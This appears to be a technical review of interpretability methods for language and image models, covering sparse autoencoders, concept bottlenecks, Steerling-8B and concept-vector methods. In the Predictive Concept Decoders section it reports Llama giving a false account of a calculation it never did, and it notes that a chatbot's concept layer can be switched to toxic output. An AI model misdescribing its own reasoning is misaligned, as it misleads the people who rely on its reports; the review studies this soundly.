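GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that express each concept. Methods that learn from examples used 144 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test had about 72 more, including difficult ones that use a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

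For steering, the models answered ten general instructions per concept while each method pushed them towards it. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the instructions and used the other five for the results. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean:

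score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the combined score 0. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
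| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means only subtracts one average activation from another and needs no training, but it beats the SAE on both tasks. Prompting the model to include the concept works far better than either method.

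In the two SAE rows, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and chose the feature that best separated the training examples. Many of the labels were evidently poor, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

Steering didn't improve, which is good evidence that a feature can detect a concept without promoting it. The linear classifier is an even clearer case, with nearly the best detection score and the lowest steering score in the table.

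The detection scores call for some caution. Counting words reaches 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough to recognise most of GPT-4o-mini's texts. A text's score is also described inconsistently, as the maximum over its tokens in one passage and as the mean in another. Taking the mean could put SAEs at a disadvantage, because their features are active on only a few tokens.

### Replies to AxBench

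Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because of how their features were labelled. They relabelled Gemma Scope features for Gemma-2-9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For each feature, they computed the share of tokens in each post that activated it and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

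On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it scored about 0.6 on this model. This is a large improvement over AxBench's SAEs, which scored less than 0.2, but prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it mainly useful in research, for confirming what a feature means.

The scores aren't directly comparable, though. AxBench started with a list of concepts and looked for a feature to match each one, whereas this study searched all the features and tags for the best-matching pairs. LoRA's score also comes from AxBench's concepts, not the new ones. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. But SAEs also came close to prompting in how well the concept appeared in the answers, which easier concepts alone don't obviously explain.

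Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, and they write that AxBench used one value for all features. But AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept too, so this can't account for much of the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen did base their choice on more data, with 20 answers per strength.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results were only slightly worse without the filter for effect on the output. The features that best match a human tag may also tend to promote it, even if most features don't. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a clearer benefit from choosing features by their influence on the model's next-token predictions, which raised the average steering score on all three models tested. The relative gain was smallest on Gemma-2-9B, the model Jørgensen and Hansen used.

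An SAE may also split a concept across several features. *MAxBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for recovering concepts, scores every feature of a public SAE by how well it separates texts with and without a concept, then tests combinations of the best ones. This makes the evaluation fairer when the SAE has split the concept, but the reader has to interpret several features together.

### Concept Component Analysis

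SAEs rest on the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions and uses few of them at a time. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive the relation between concepts and activations from next-token prediction itself. In their theory, hidden concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment generate both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ over z of p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

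Here z lists the value of every concept. The formula makes the strong assumption that the next token depends on the earlier text only through these concepts. For example, if the model has to repeat a surname from the first paragraph, the surname must count as a concept.

The main result needs three further conditions. The vectors g(y) for different tokens must be varied enough to span the whole activation space. The text so far must almost completely settle the value of every concept. Finally, any two next tokens, taken alone, must imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. Under these conditions,

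h ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b

The final activation is then approximately a weighted sum of log-probabilities, one for each possible value of each concept.

The second condition is more plausible late in a text than early, since "The film was" leaves the sentiment open. The third is harder to accept, because "surgeon" surely makes a medical topic more likely than "banana" does, and the theorem requires such differences to shrink towards zero as the concepts become more certain. Liu and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that a single token usually relates to only a few of the concepts. The theorem also covers only the activation that the model multiplies with g(y), so it doesn't apply directly to middle layers or to BERT's classification token.

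ConCA resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with two changes. First, its encoder has no ReLU, because log-probabilities are negative and a ReLU would set them to zero. It uses normalisation instead to limit overfitting. Second, it applies the sparsity penalty after converting the log-probabilities back into something like probabilities.

The second change is necessary because an ordinary penalty pushes every value towards 0, and a log-probability of 0 means certainty. Suppose a biography is about surgery with probability 0.9 and about music with probability 0.01. The logarithms are −0.11 and −4.61, so penalising them would push the model towards finding music in every biography. Penalising the probabilities themselves favours explanations with few concepts, as intended.

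Liu and colleagues trained ConCA on 200 million tokens of general text and compared it with three kinds of SAE on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. For each of 27 concepts, they trained a linear classifier on pairs of words that differ only in that concept, and used it to estimate the concept's log-probability. The best ConCA version had a correlation of roughly 0.70 to 0.80 with this estimate, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs.

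This measure favours ConCA because a feature scores higher if it tracks a log-probability over its whole range, and an SAE feature is zero whenever its concept is absent. Suppose the estimate follows a normal distribution, and an SAE feature matches the upper half perfectly and is zero for the rest. The correlation is then only about 0.86.

Tests on other tasks are less affected by this. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the features for 113 tasks, using 4 to 128 examples per task. ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the differences weren't statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of the eight datasets whose text differed from the training examples, for instance because it had been translated or had letters inserted. These experiments don't change a concept while the model generates text, so they are only evidence about detecting concepts.

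### Predictive Concept Decoders

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train a second language model to explain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama itself stays unchanged, unlike a generator with a built-in concept layer. An encoder reads Llama's activations at layer 15 and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts at each token. A decoder, a copy of Llama with a small number of added weights, receives only these concepts and has to answer questions about what the original model is doing.

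Training starts with ordinary web text cut into three pieces of 16 tokens. The original Llama processes the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third. Training therefore favors concepts that help predict the coming text, whereas an SAE learns features that help rebuild the current activation. Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's marital status. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to the answer.

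With fewer than 36 million training tokens, predicting text produced concepts that were easier to describe in words than those SAEs learned by reconstruction from the same text. With more data, SAEs with 50 active features did better. Improvement also levelled off in SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained to preserve Llama's predictions, and they suspect that this goal is too easy to keep improving the concepts.

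Huang and colleagues then tested whether the decoder could reveal information that Llama's own answers leave out. In one test, they asked Llama for a prime number, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a secret shortcut. When they asked how it had found the number, Llama tended to describe a calculation it hadn't done. The decoder's answers mentioned the shortcut much more often than Llama's did. The decoder did best when they removed the concept bottleneck and gave it the full activations, so the 16 concepts had lost some of the relevant information.

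In another test, Huang and colleagues added a known concept, such as oceans, to Llama's activations. The decoder's output named the concept far more often than Llama's did. But when they looked only at the labels of the 16 closest concepts, an SAE's were more directly relevant. They conclude that standard SAEs may still be the best source of concepts for a person to read.

The decoder's answers can also be plausible without being true. Llama refused 50 harmful requests and usually cited safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. But that label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be just as active on harmless requests.

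The evidence is better for an arithmetic mistake, where an intervention supports the decoder's explanation. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and about 30% of the decoder's answers linked Llama's processing to times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing Llama's date neurons corrects the mistake.

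## Can a concept layer be built into decoders as it is into encoders?

A concept bottleneck works about as well in decoders as in encoders for text classification, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. For text generation, the named concepts aren't enough to predict the next word, so the model also needs a second channel without named concepts. That channel can end up carrying the information that the named concepts were meant to carry.

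The bottleneck first gives the input x a score for each of k concepts. A simple layer, usually linear, then turns the scores into a label:

x → (c₁, …, cₖ) → y, with score(y) = w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + b

Each label y has its own weights w and offset b. Suppose an occupation classifier has only two concepts, and "surgeon" leads "nurse" by 2 · Surgery − 3 · HospitalCare. The classifier scores "He helps after surgery." at 0.9 for Surgery and 0.4 for HospitalCare, so the lead is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and the label is "surgeon". A user who sees that the text describes care can raise HospitalCare to 0.8, a correction that researchers call an intervention. The lead then falls to −0.6 and the label becomes "nurse". This classifier has no concept for gender, but "he" could still influence the score for Surgery.

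Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks for image classifiers in 2020, using images in which people had labelled the concepts. These labels are expensive, so later versions try to avoid them. Some use concept vectors, which still require labelled examples, or CLIP, which restricts the choice of image network, as Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues explain in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). Label-free bottlenecks (2023) avoid both limits by using an automatic tool to match units in the network to concepts. A classifier with enough concept scores can be accurate even if the scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. VLG-CBM (2024) therefore also measures how many concepts each prediction effectively uses.

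### From images to text

Koh and colleagues resized a layer of the image network to have one unit per concept. Shrinking a layer of BERT this way would damage its representation of the text. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) instead added a small layer after the language model. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, an older recurrent network (LSTM) and GPT-2, a small decoder.

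The concepts for restaurant reviews include food, service and noise, and those for film reviews include acting and storyline. Each can be positive, negative or unknown. People had labelled these concepts in some of the reviews, and ChatGPT labelled the rest. It also proposed further concepts, such as "soundtrack", and labelled them after being given three examples labelled by people.

Some of ChatGPT's labels are wrong, and training on them directly can lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues therefore trained on weighted averages of pairs of reviews. If z is a review's activation, a pair becomes

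z = λzᵢ + (1 − λ)zⱼ, with λ ≥ 0.5

and the concept labels and final labels are averaged with the same λ. The table gives accuracy on restaurant reviews, in per cent.

| Model | Human labels: no concept layer | Human labels: concept layer | ChatGPT's labels added: no concept layer | ChatGPT's labels added: concept layer | Concept layer with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.75 | 67.27 | 71.81 | 68.23 | 70.58 |
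| RoBERTa | 71.36 | 70.98 | 73.12 | 69.85 | 72.88 |
| GPT-2 | 66.69 | 64.04 | 67.26 | 63.57 | 65.54 |

GPT-2 loses the most accuracy in each comparison, but at most 2.3 points more than an encoder. Part of the difference could arise because Tan and colleagues pooled the activations of all tokens, and in GPT-2 the activations of early tokens can't contain information about the rest of the review. On film reviews, GPT-2 with a concept layer and averaging was slightly more accurate than GPT-2 without a concept layer (97.89% against 97.64%), while BERT was slightly less accurate with the layer than without it.

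Tan and colleagues got the best results by training the language model on concepts and final labels together, whereas in the image experiments, training the two stages separately had worked about equally well. Concept labels can also help a weak model learn the task: the LSTM improved from 40.57% to 56.47% on the human-labelled restaurant reviews.

Correcting wrong concept scores improved accuracy, and more corrections helped more. The researchers didn't test very large language models.

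### Hundreds of concepts for a classifier

Sun and colleagues applied concept layers to much larger datasets, with up to 560,000 training texts. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, which gave between 208 and 476 concepts per task. Asking a language model whether each concept applies to each text would have taken about 267 million queries on the largest task. They instead multiplied the sentence embeddings of the concept and the text:

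concept score = e(concept) · e(text)

This took less than two hours. They then trained the language model and concept layer to reproduce the scores. They also trained a linear layer to predict the class from the concepts, favouring solutions that use few of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the concept layer and then for the same model fine-tuned without one.

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia categories |
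|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 94.1 / 94.6 | 98.1 / 97.8 | 94.5 / 95.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 |
| GPT-2 | 90.7 / 91.5 | 97.3 / 97.6 | 92.6 / 94.5 | 99.2 / 99.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.9 / 96.1 | 98.6 / 96.3 | 94.7 / 95.4 | 99.3 / 99.3 |

The largest loss is 1.9 points, for GPT-2 on news. Gemma, a larger decoder, loses less than a point on any task. Its gain on Yelp is probably due more to a weak comparison model than to the concept layer, since the comparison model did worse there than the much smaller GPT-2.

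These accuracies depend on a correction that makes the concepts less trustworthy. Before training the concept layer, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text. This raised RoBERTa's average accuracy by about 3.5 points. But a positive restaurant review now gets a zero for "overpriced" even if the reviewer complains about the prices, so the concept layer learns something closer to "negative review that mentions prices" than to "overpriced".

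Switching off the "overpriced" concept changed 2,726 Yelp predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about prices. It may have missed complaints in the other 21%, or the concept may partly represent negative reviews in general. Human raters scored how well concepts matched their most typical texts, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5. They saw only texts that scored high on a concept, so they wouldn't have noticed positive reviews that complained about prices but scored zero on "overpriced".

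### Why generation needs a second channel

A generator needs more information about a text than a classifier, which can discard everything that doesn't affect the label. For example, "The goalkeeper dropped the" and "The match will start at" may have identical scores for sport, business and politics. A model that predicted the next word from those scores alone would have to make the same prediction for both. Adding a few hundred concepts would separate some cases, but wouldn't capture all the grammar and facts that the next word depends on.

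Sun and colleagues therefore add an unrestricted channel u, a vector whose entries have no assigned meaning. The scores for all possible next tokens are

scores = W₁c + W₂u

where c holds the concept scores. Image researchers had already used this arrangement in classifiers and generators. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) adapted concept layers from image generators to language models that write protein sequences.

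But u can also carry information about the concepts. Suppose one model gives the word "goal" 2 points from the sports concept and 0.5 from u, while another gives it 0 from the concept and 2.5 from u. Both predict the same text, so next-token training doesn't favor the first. Switching off the sports concept, however, would affect only the first model's predictions.

To discourage this leakage, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to recognise the concept from u. At the same time, they train u to leave that classifier undecided, by minimising

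L_e = p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ

where p₁ to pₖ are the classifier's probabilities for the concepts. With four concepts, this is 0 when the classifier is certain and −1.39 when it gives each one a probability of 25%. They discard the classifier after training. The full objective also rewards correct concept scores and next-token predictions, and it limits the weights from the concepts to the vocabulary.

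### Does the training prevent leakage?

The generation experiments used far fewer concepts than the classification experiments. Each class label served as one concept, giving two each for film reviews and Yelp reviews, four for news and 14 for DBpedia. The researchers say that automatic scoring could supply more detailed concepts, but they didn't test this in generation.

They tested control by setting one concept to 100 and the others to 0, then generating 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate RoBERTa classifier checked whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The table covers Llama 3 8B. Perplexity measures how poorly an unmodified Llama 3 predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

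| Task | Success by chance | Success without leakage training | Success with it | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity without leakage training | Perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| News topics | 25% | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia categories | 7% | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

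The leakage training clearly makes the concepts easier to control. Sun and colleagues describe the results without it as close to random, but the success rate on news and DBpedia is still two to three times chance. With it, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B also reached success rates between 82% and 93%, except for Mistral on news, which reached 62%.

Control comes with some loss of fluency. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity small, since incoherent text can have a perplexity of about 500. But perplexity on Yelp reviews was twice that of the ordinary model. Most of that increase appeared even without the leakage training, so it must come from the concept layer or its training. On film reviews, by contrast, the leakage training nearly doubled perplexity.

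Successful control doesn't prove that the leakage has stopped. Setting a concept to 100 may overpower what u contributes, even if the concept contributes little at its normal value. A linear classifier can also miss information that the model uses. The table below is an invented example in which the four values of u are equally common. A word's score is the product of u and the word's vector, shown in the heading.

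| Topic | u | goal (1, 1) | match (−1, −1) | shares (1, −1) | profit (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Business | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Business | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The word with the highest score always fits the topic, so the model can write about sport or business using u alone. But the average u is the same for both topics, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way would give each topic 50%, and the leakage penalty would be at its minimum. Training a more flexible classifier on u after the model is finished would reveal this kind of leakage.

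Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four concepts: harmless request, harmful request, harmless answer and toxic answer. It recognised toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy and gave the type of answer it was set to give 91% of the time. Anyone with access to the concept layer can therefore switch the chatbot to toxic answers.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has built a much larger concept layer into Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its launch post, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its context, to concepts and to training data. However, the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026), explains that tracing a token to training data means finding similar training texts, which need not have influenced the output.

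Steerling is a diffusion model that learns to fill in hidden tokens, as BERT does, whereas an ordinary autoregressive decoder writes one token at a time from left to right. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, and each token can use the others in its block and those in earlier blocks, but not those in later ones. Guide Labs chose this design partly because concepts often span several words. Because of this design, the results on Steerling are not direct evidence about decoders such as Llama, although Guide Labs also trained smaller autoregressive models with the same concept layer.

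#### How the concept layer works

The layer sits just before the output and splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without names, and ε is the residual. Since the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

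Guide Labs built a labelling system for over a trillion tokens of training text, but it labels passages rather than individual words. The model therefore gives each token t a probability kₜ for a concept and combines them into a probability for the whole passage:

probability for the passage = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − k_T)

If a concept has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.64. One token with a high probability is enough to satisfy a positive label.

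Two kinds of leakage can occur. First, the unnamed concepts can duplicate the named ones, so training penalises correlations between k and u. The penalty detects only linear relationships, so it would miss the pattern in the sport and business example too. Second, a named concept can carry extra information, as when a "sports" score also encodes gender. To prevent this, Guide Labs often replaced the predicted concept scores with the correct labels during training. Correlation between k and u nevertheless rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, as the model began to rely more on its own predictions. The company revised the procedure for a shorter second stage.

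#### What the exact sum doesn't prove

The residual ε is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts always add up to h, whatever the concepts are, and the exact sum can't confirm that the concepts are right. Suppose a word has a score of 4, of which "surgery" contributes 1, the unnamed concepts 2 and the residual 1. If the layer assigned 3 to "surgery" instead, the residual would become −1 and the total would still be 4. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which is a stronger claim than the formula supports.

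During training, Guide Labs sometimes drops the residual, which pushes the model to rely on the named and unnamed concepts. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the output scores, but this figure includes the unnamed ones. The measure also adds up absolute values, so if the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4.5 and the residual 0.5, it gives 95%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 1. Removing the residual would have raised the measure to 100%, but Guide Labs kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

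Simulus, a user of the online forum LessWrong, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its outputs. The exact sum doesn't resolve this objection. Interventions could, but the pretrained model responded poorly when Guide Labs tried to steer it towards 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2.

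| Method | Concept present | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Concept vector added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Adding the vector produced more of the concept than prompting did, but it greatly reduced quality. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes both problems to leaving steering out of the main training run, and it included steering in the second stage.

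#### The cost of the concept layer

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer affects Steerling's score, since its data and diffusion training also differ. For example, its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell in the second half of the main training run, and the company traced the decline to hiding too many input tokens.

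The smaller models allow a better comparison because Guide Labs trained autoregressive and diffusion versions with and without the layer, on the same data. It concludes that the layer reduces performance only slightly and that this loss doesn't grow with scale. In the autoregressive models, concept prediction and the other three interpretability measures improved as compute increased. These results are the best evidence in the study that such a layer can work in a real decoder, but the largest of these models used only about 1/250 of Steerling's compute.

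The fitted curves are less reliable for predicting how much the concept layer would worsen large decoders' predictions. They probably overstate how much models with the layer improve with size, because the layer takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models and makes them unusually weak. This bias, which Guide Labs itself warns of, would explain why the curves imply that, with unlimited compute and data, the autoregressive model would predict better with the layer (a loss of 1.19) than without it (1.86).

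#### Tests by other researchers

Outside studies have used Steerling's concepts but provide little evidence that the explanations are correct. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gave the model 45 medical prompts and examined what changed when examples in the prompt made its answers more overconfident. The largest shifts were in concepts for procedures and general reasoning, not medical ones. These shifts may help explain the overconfidence, but the concept scores alone can't show that those concepts caused it.

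*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also used Steerling. Its subtitle states that mechanistic methods can't correct language model errors "despite near-perfect internal representations". The paper says Steerling's 33,732 named concepts come from a medical collection, whereas Guide Labs describes them as a general library drawn from web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

A more direct test would remove all the named medical concepts from Steerling's activations, leave the unnamed concepts and the residual unchanged, and ask the model medical questions. If it could still answer them, the medical information must also be present outside the named concepts. Even if it could not answer them, the test would cover only the last step of the computation and leave the layers before the bottleneck unexplained. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many text models have only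 one concept stage, near the output, and proposes bottlenecks at several layers.

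## What has to change for image classifiers, and what has been tried?

Several of the methods for text were originally developed to explain image classifiers, so applying them to images partly means undoing their adaptation to text. They work well on convolutional networks by the usual measures. Vision Transformers are closer to BERT, but researchers have found it harder to show that the concepts affect these models' predictions, partly because of which activations the researchers changed.

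### From TCAV to CRAFT

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is the supervised method that made concept vectors popular. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used it to ask questions such as whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The user collects a few dozen striped pictures and a set of random ones, and a linear classifier trained on their activations at one layer gives the concept vector v. If sₖ(h) is the network's score for class k given the activation h, the sensitivity to the concept is

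S(x) = ∇sₖ(h(x)) · v

and the TCAV score is the share of pictures of class k for which S(x) is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. The size of the increase doesn't matter, so a concept with a tiny effect on every picture can get a perfect score.

Any set of pictures, even a random set, gives a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a vector for each concept repeatedly, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept the concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test rules out meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes may still represent something other than the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, so the vector had probably picked up suits and ties.

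TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed this limit with ACE, which finds concepts by clustering image segments. ACE takes 50 pictures of one class and segments each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that textures, parts and whole objects can all form concepts. It resizes each segment, fills the space around it with grey and passes it through the network separately. K-means sorts the activations into 25 clusters, ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and TCAV scores the clusters that remain.

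People found these concepts coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six pictures correctly 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled. The network's predictions also depended on the concepts. Removing the five most important ones made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected.

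ACE discards most of its segments, however. Fifty pictures give about 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) criticised this loss and the rule that each segment belongs to only one concept. It replaced clustering with NMF, and TCAV scores with Sobol indices. It also used crops instead of segments, because filling in a segment's surroundings can create artefacts, and many image networks have seen crops during training.

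COCKATIEL is the text version of CRAFT, with sentences in place of crops, but it left out two parts that could be useful for text. One is recursion, in which CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that most activate a hard-to-understand concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues argue that this helps because the last layers blend distinct concepts belonging to the same class. LACOAT's last-layer clusters had the same problem, and splitting them at an earlier layer might separate complaints about a dull plot from complaints about bad acting.

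The other part is a way of tracing a concept back to pixels with gradients. A coefficient in NMF is the solution of an optimisation problem, so there is no ready formula to differentiate. But among the concepts with positive coefficients, the solution for a new activation h satisfies

u V Vᵀ = h Vᵀ, so u = h Vᵀ (V Vᵀ)⁻¹

where V contains only those concepts' vectors. As long as the same coefficients stay positive, this has an ordinary derivative, and any gradient-based method can highlight the pixels behind a concept. COCKATIEL removes words and recalculates instead, which is simpler but needs one run per word.

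CRAFT can help explain strange mistakes. When a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow. In another test, participants studied explanations and then predicted the classifier's outputs for new images. CRAFT's explanations significantly improved their predictions in two of three scenarios. ConSim later used the same kind of test for text, with a language model instead of human participants.

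### What takes the place of words?

A text already consists of words, while an image has to be divided into units, and the choice affects which concepts can appear.

| Unit | Example | Units per image | Does the activation include the surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | ACE | about 145 | No, each segment runs separately |
| Crop | CRAFT | depends on crop size | No, each crop runs separately |
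| Position in a convolutional layer | ResNet34, last layer | 49 | Yes, within a limited region |
| Patch token | ViT-B/16 | 196 | Yes, potentially the whole image |

Running a crop separately makes its content easy to identify, but the network may treat a wheel on its own differently from a wheel on a van. Positions and patch tokens avoid this problem because they come from a run on the whole image, but they are harder to interpret. A square of 16 by 16 pixels may contain a quarter of an ear and some background, and its activation may reflect something elsewhere in the image.

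Position also needs more care in images than in text. TCAV joins the activations at all positions into one long vector, so its concept vector has a separate weight for each position. As a result, "grass at the bottom" and "grass at the top" could look like different concepts. Treating each position as a separate row of the activation matrix avoids this problem in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere. A vision Transformer adds position information to its patches, so some of the concepts found in it may partly represent a location in the image.

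LACOAT filters words by frequency, but this has no direct equivalent for images because no two photographs contain exactly the same patch. ACE instead counts after clustering. It keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the pictures, and keeps less widespread clusters only if they have enough segments. This removes, for example, a patch of lawn that appears in one picture of a police van. It could also remove a watermark that appears in 5% of the pictures and decides the label wherever it appears, which is a shortcut an explanation should reveal.

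ACE's filter also doesn't save memory, because it runs after the clustering. With 196 patches per image, about 1,000 images would bring LACOAT close to its memory limit. The practical options are to sample patches at random, to work on one class at a time as ACE and CRAFT do, or to use a method that needs less memory, such as k-means.

### Convolutional networks

Because most convolutional classifiers only average the activations before their final linear layer, the last stage is unusually easy to explain. With n positions, the score for class k is

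scoreₖ = wₖ · (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ + bₖ

If uᵢⱼ is the coefficient of concept j at position i, that concept contributes

(wₖ · vⱼ) · (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢⱼ

to the score. Setting the concept's coefficients to zero lowers the rebuilt score by exactly this amount, and each position's share of it is known too. A heat map of the shares is therefore exact at this layer, though each position has also drawn on the pixels around it. No later attention layer can bring the concept back.

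However, averaging over positions before learning the concepts can hide them. Suppose every picture of a cat has four positions, with a coefficient of 4 for "pointed ears" at one of them and 0 at the others, and a coefficient of 1 for "fur" at all four. Both concepts average 1, so after pooling, every picture contains the same mixture of the two and no factorisation can separate them. Before pooling, three positions in each picture contain only fur, so the concepts are easy to tell apart. CRAFT pools only within each crop, so the mixture of ears and fur still differs between a crop of the head and a crop of the back.

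Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, learn concepts from the unpooled positions and also give them names. In their method, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), GPT-4o-mini first proposes 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for cats. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, then locates each concept. LAD draws a small red circle at one position after another and records the match each time. These matches form a matrix S of fixed coefficients, and LAD learns only the concept vectors:

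minimise ½ ‖A − SV‖² subject to V ≥ 0

Ordinary NMF would fit both S and V. For a new image, LAD keeps V fixed and calculates new coefficients from the classifier's activations, without using CLIP again.

The researchers compared LAD with three methods based on NMF: CRAFT; ICE, an earlier factorisation method for convolutional networks; and FACE, which also trains the reconstruction to give the original prediction. They used a ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 on 364 kinds of scene from Places365. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added, and deletion measures how much it worsens as they are removed. Higher is better for both.

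| Method | ImageNet: recovery | Insertion | Deletion | Places365: recovery | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

Recovery accuracy is close to 1 for every method, so it separates the methods much less well than deletion does. High recovery accuracy is easy to achieve when each class has its own concepts. Replacing every cat picture's activation with the average for cats would probably preserve nearly all the "cat" predictions, but it would explain nothing about individual pictures.

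When Akash and colleagues let NMF choose the coefficients instead of fixing them with CLIP, recovery stayed at 1.000 but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. Using names evidently helps the method find more influential directions, but names aren't necessary for this, since FACE scores higher on deletion without them.

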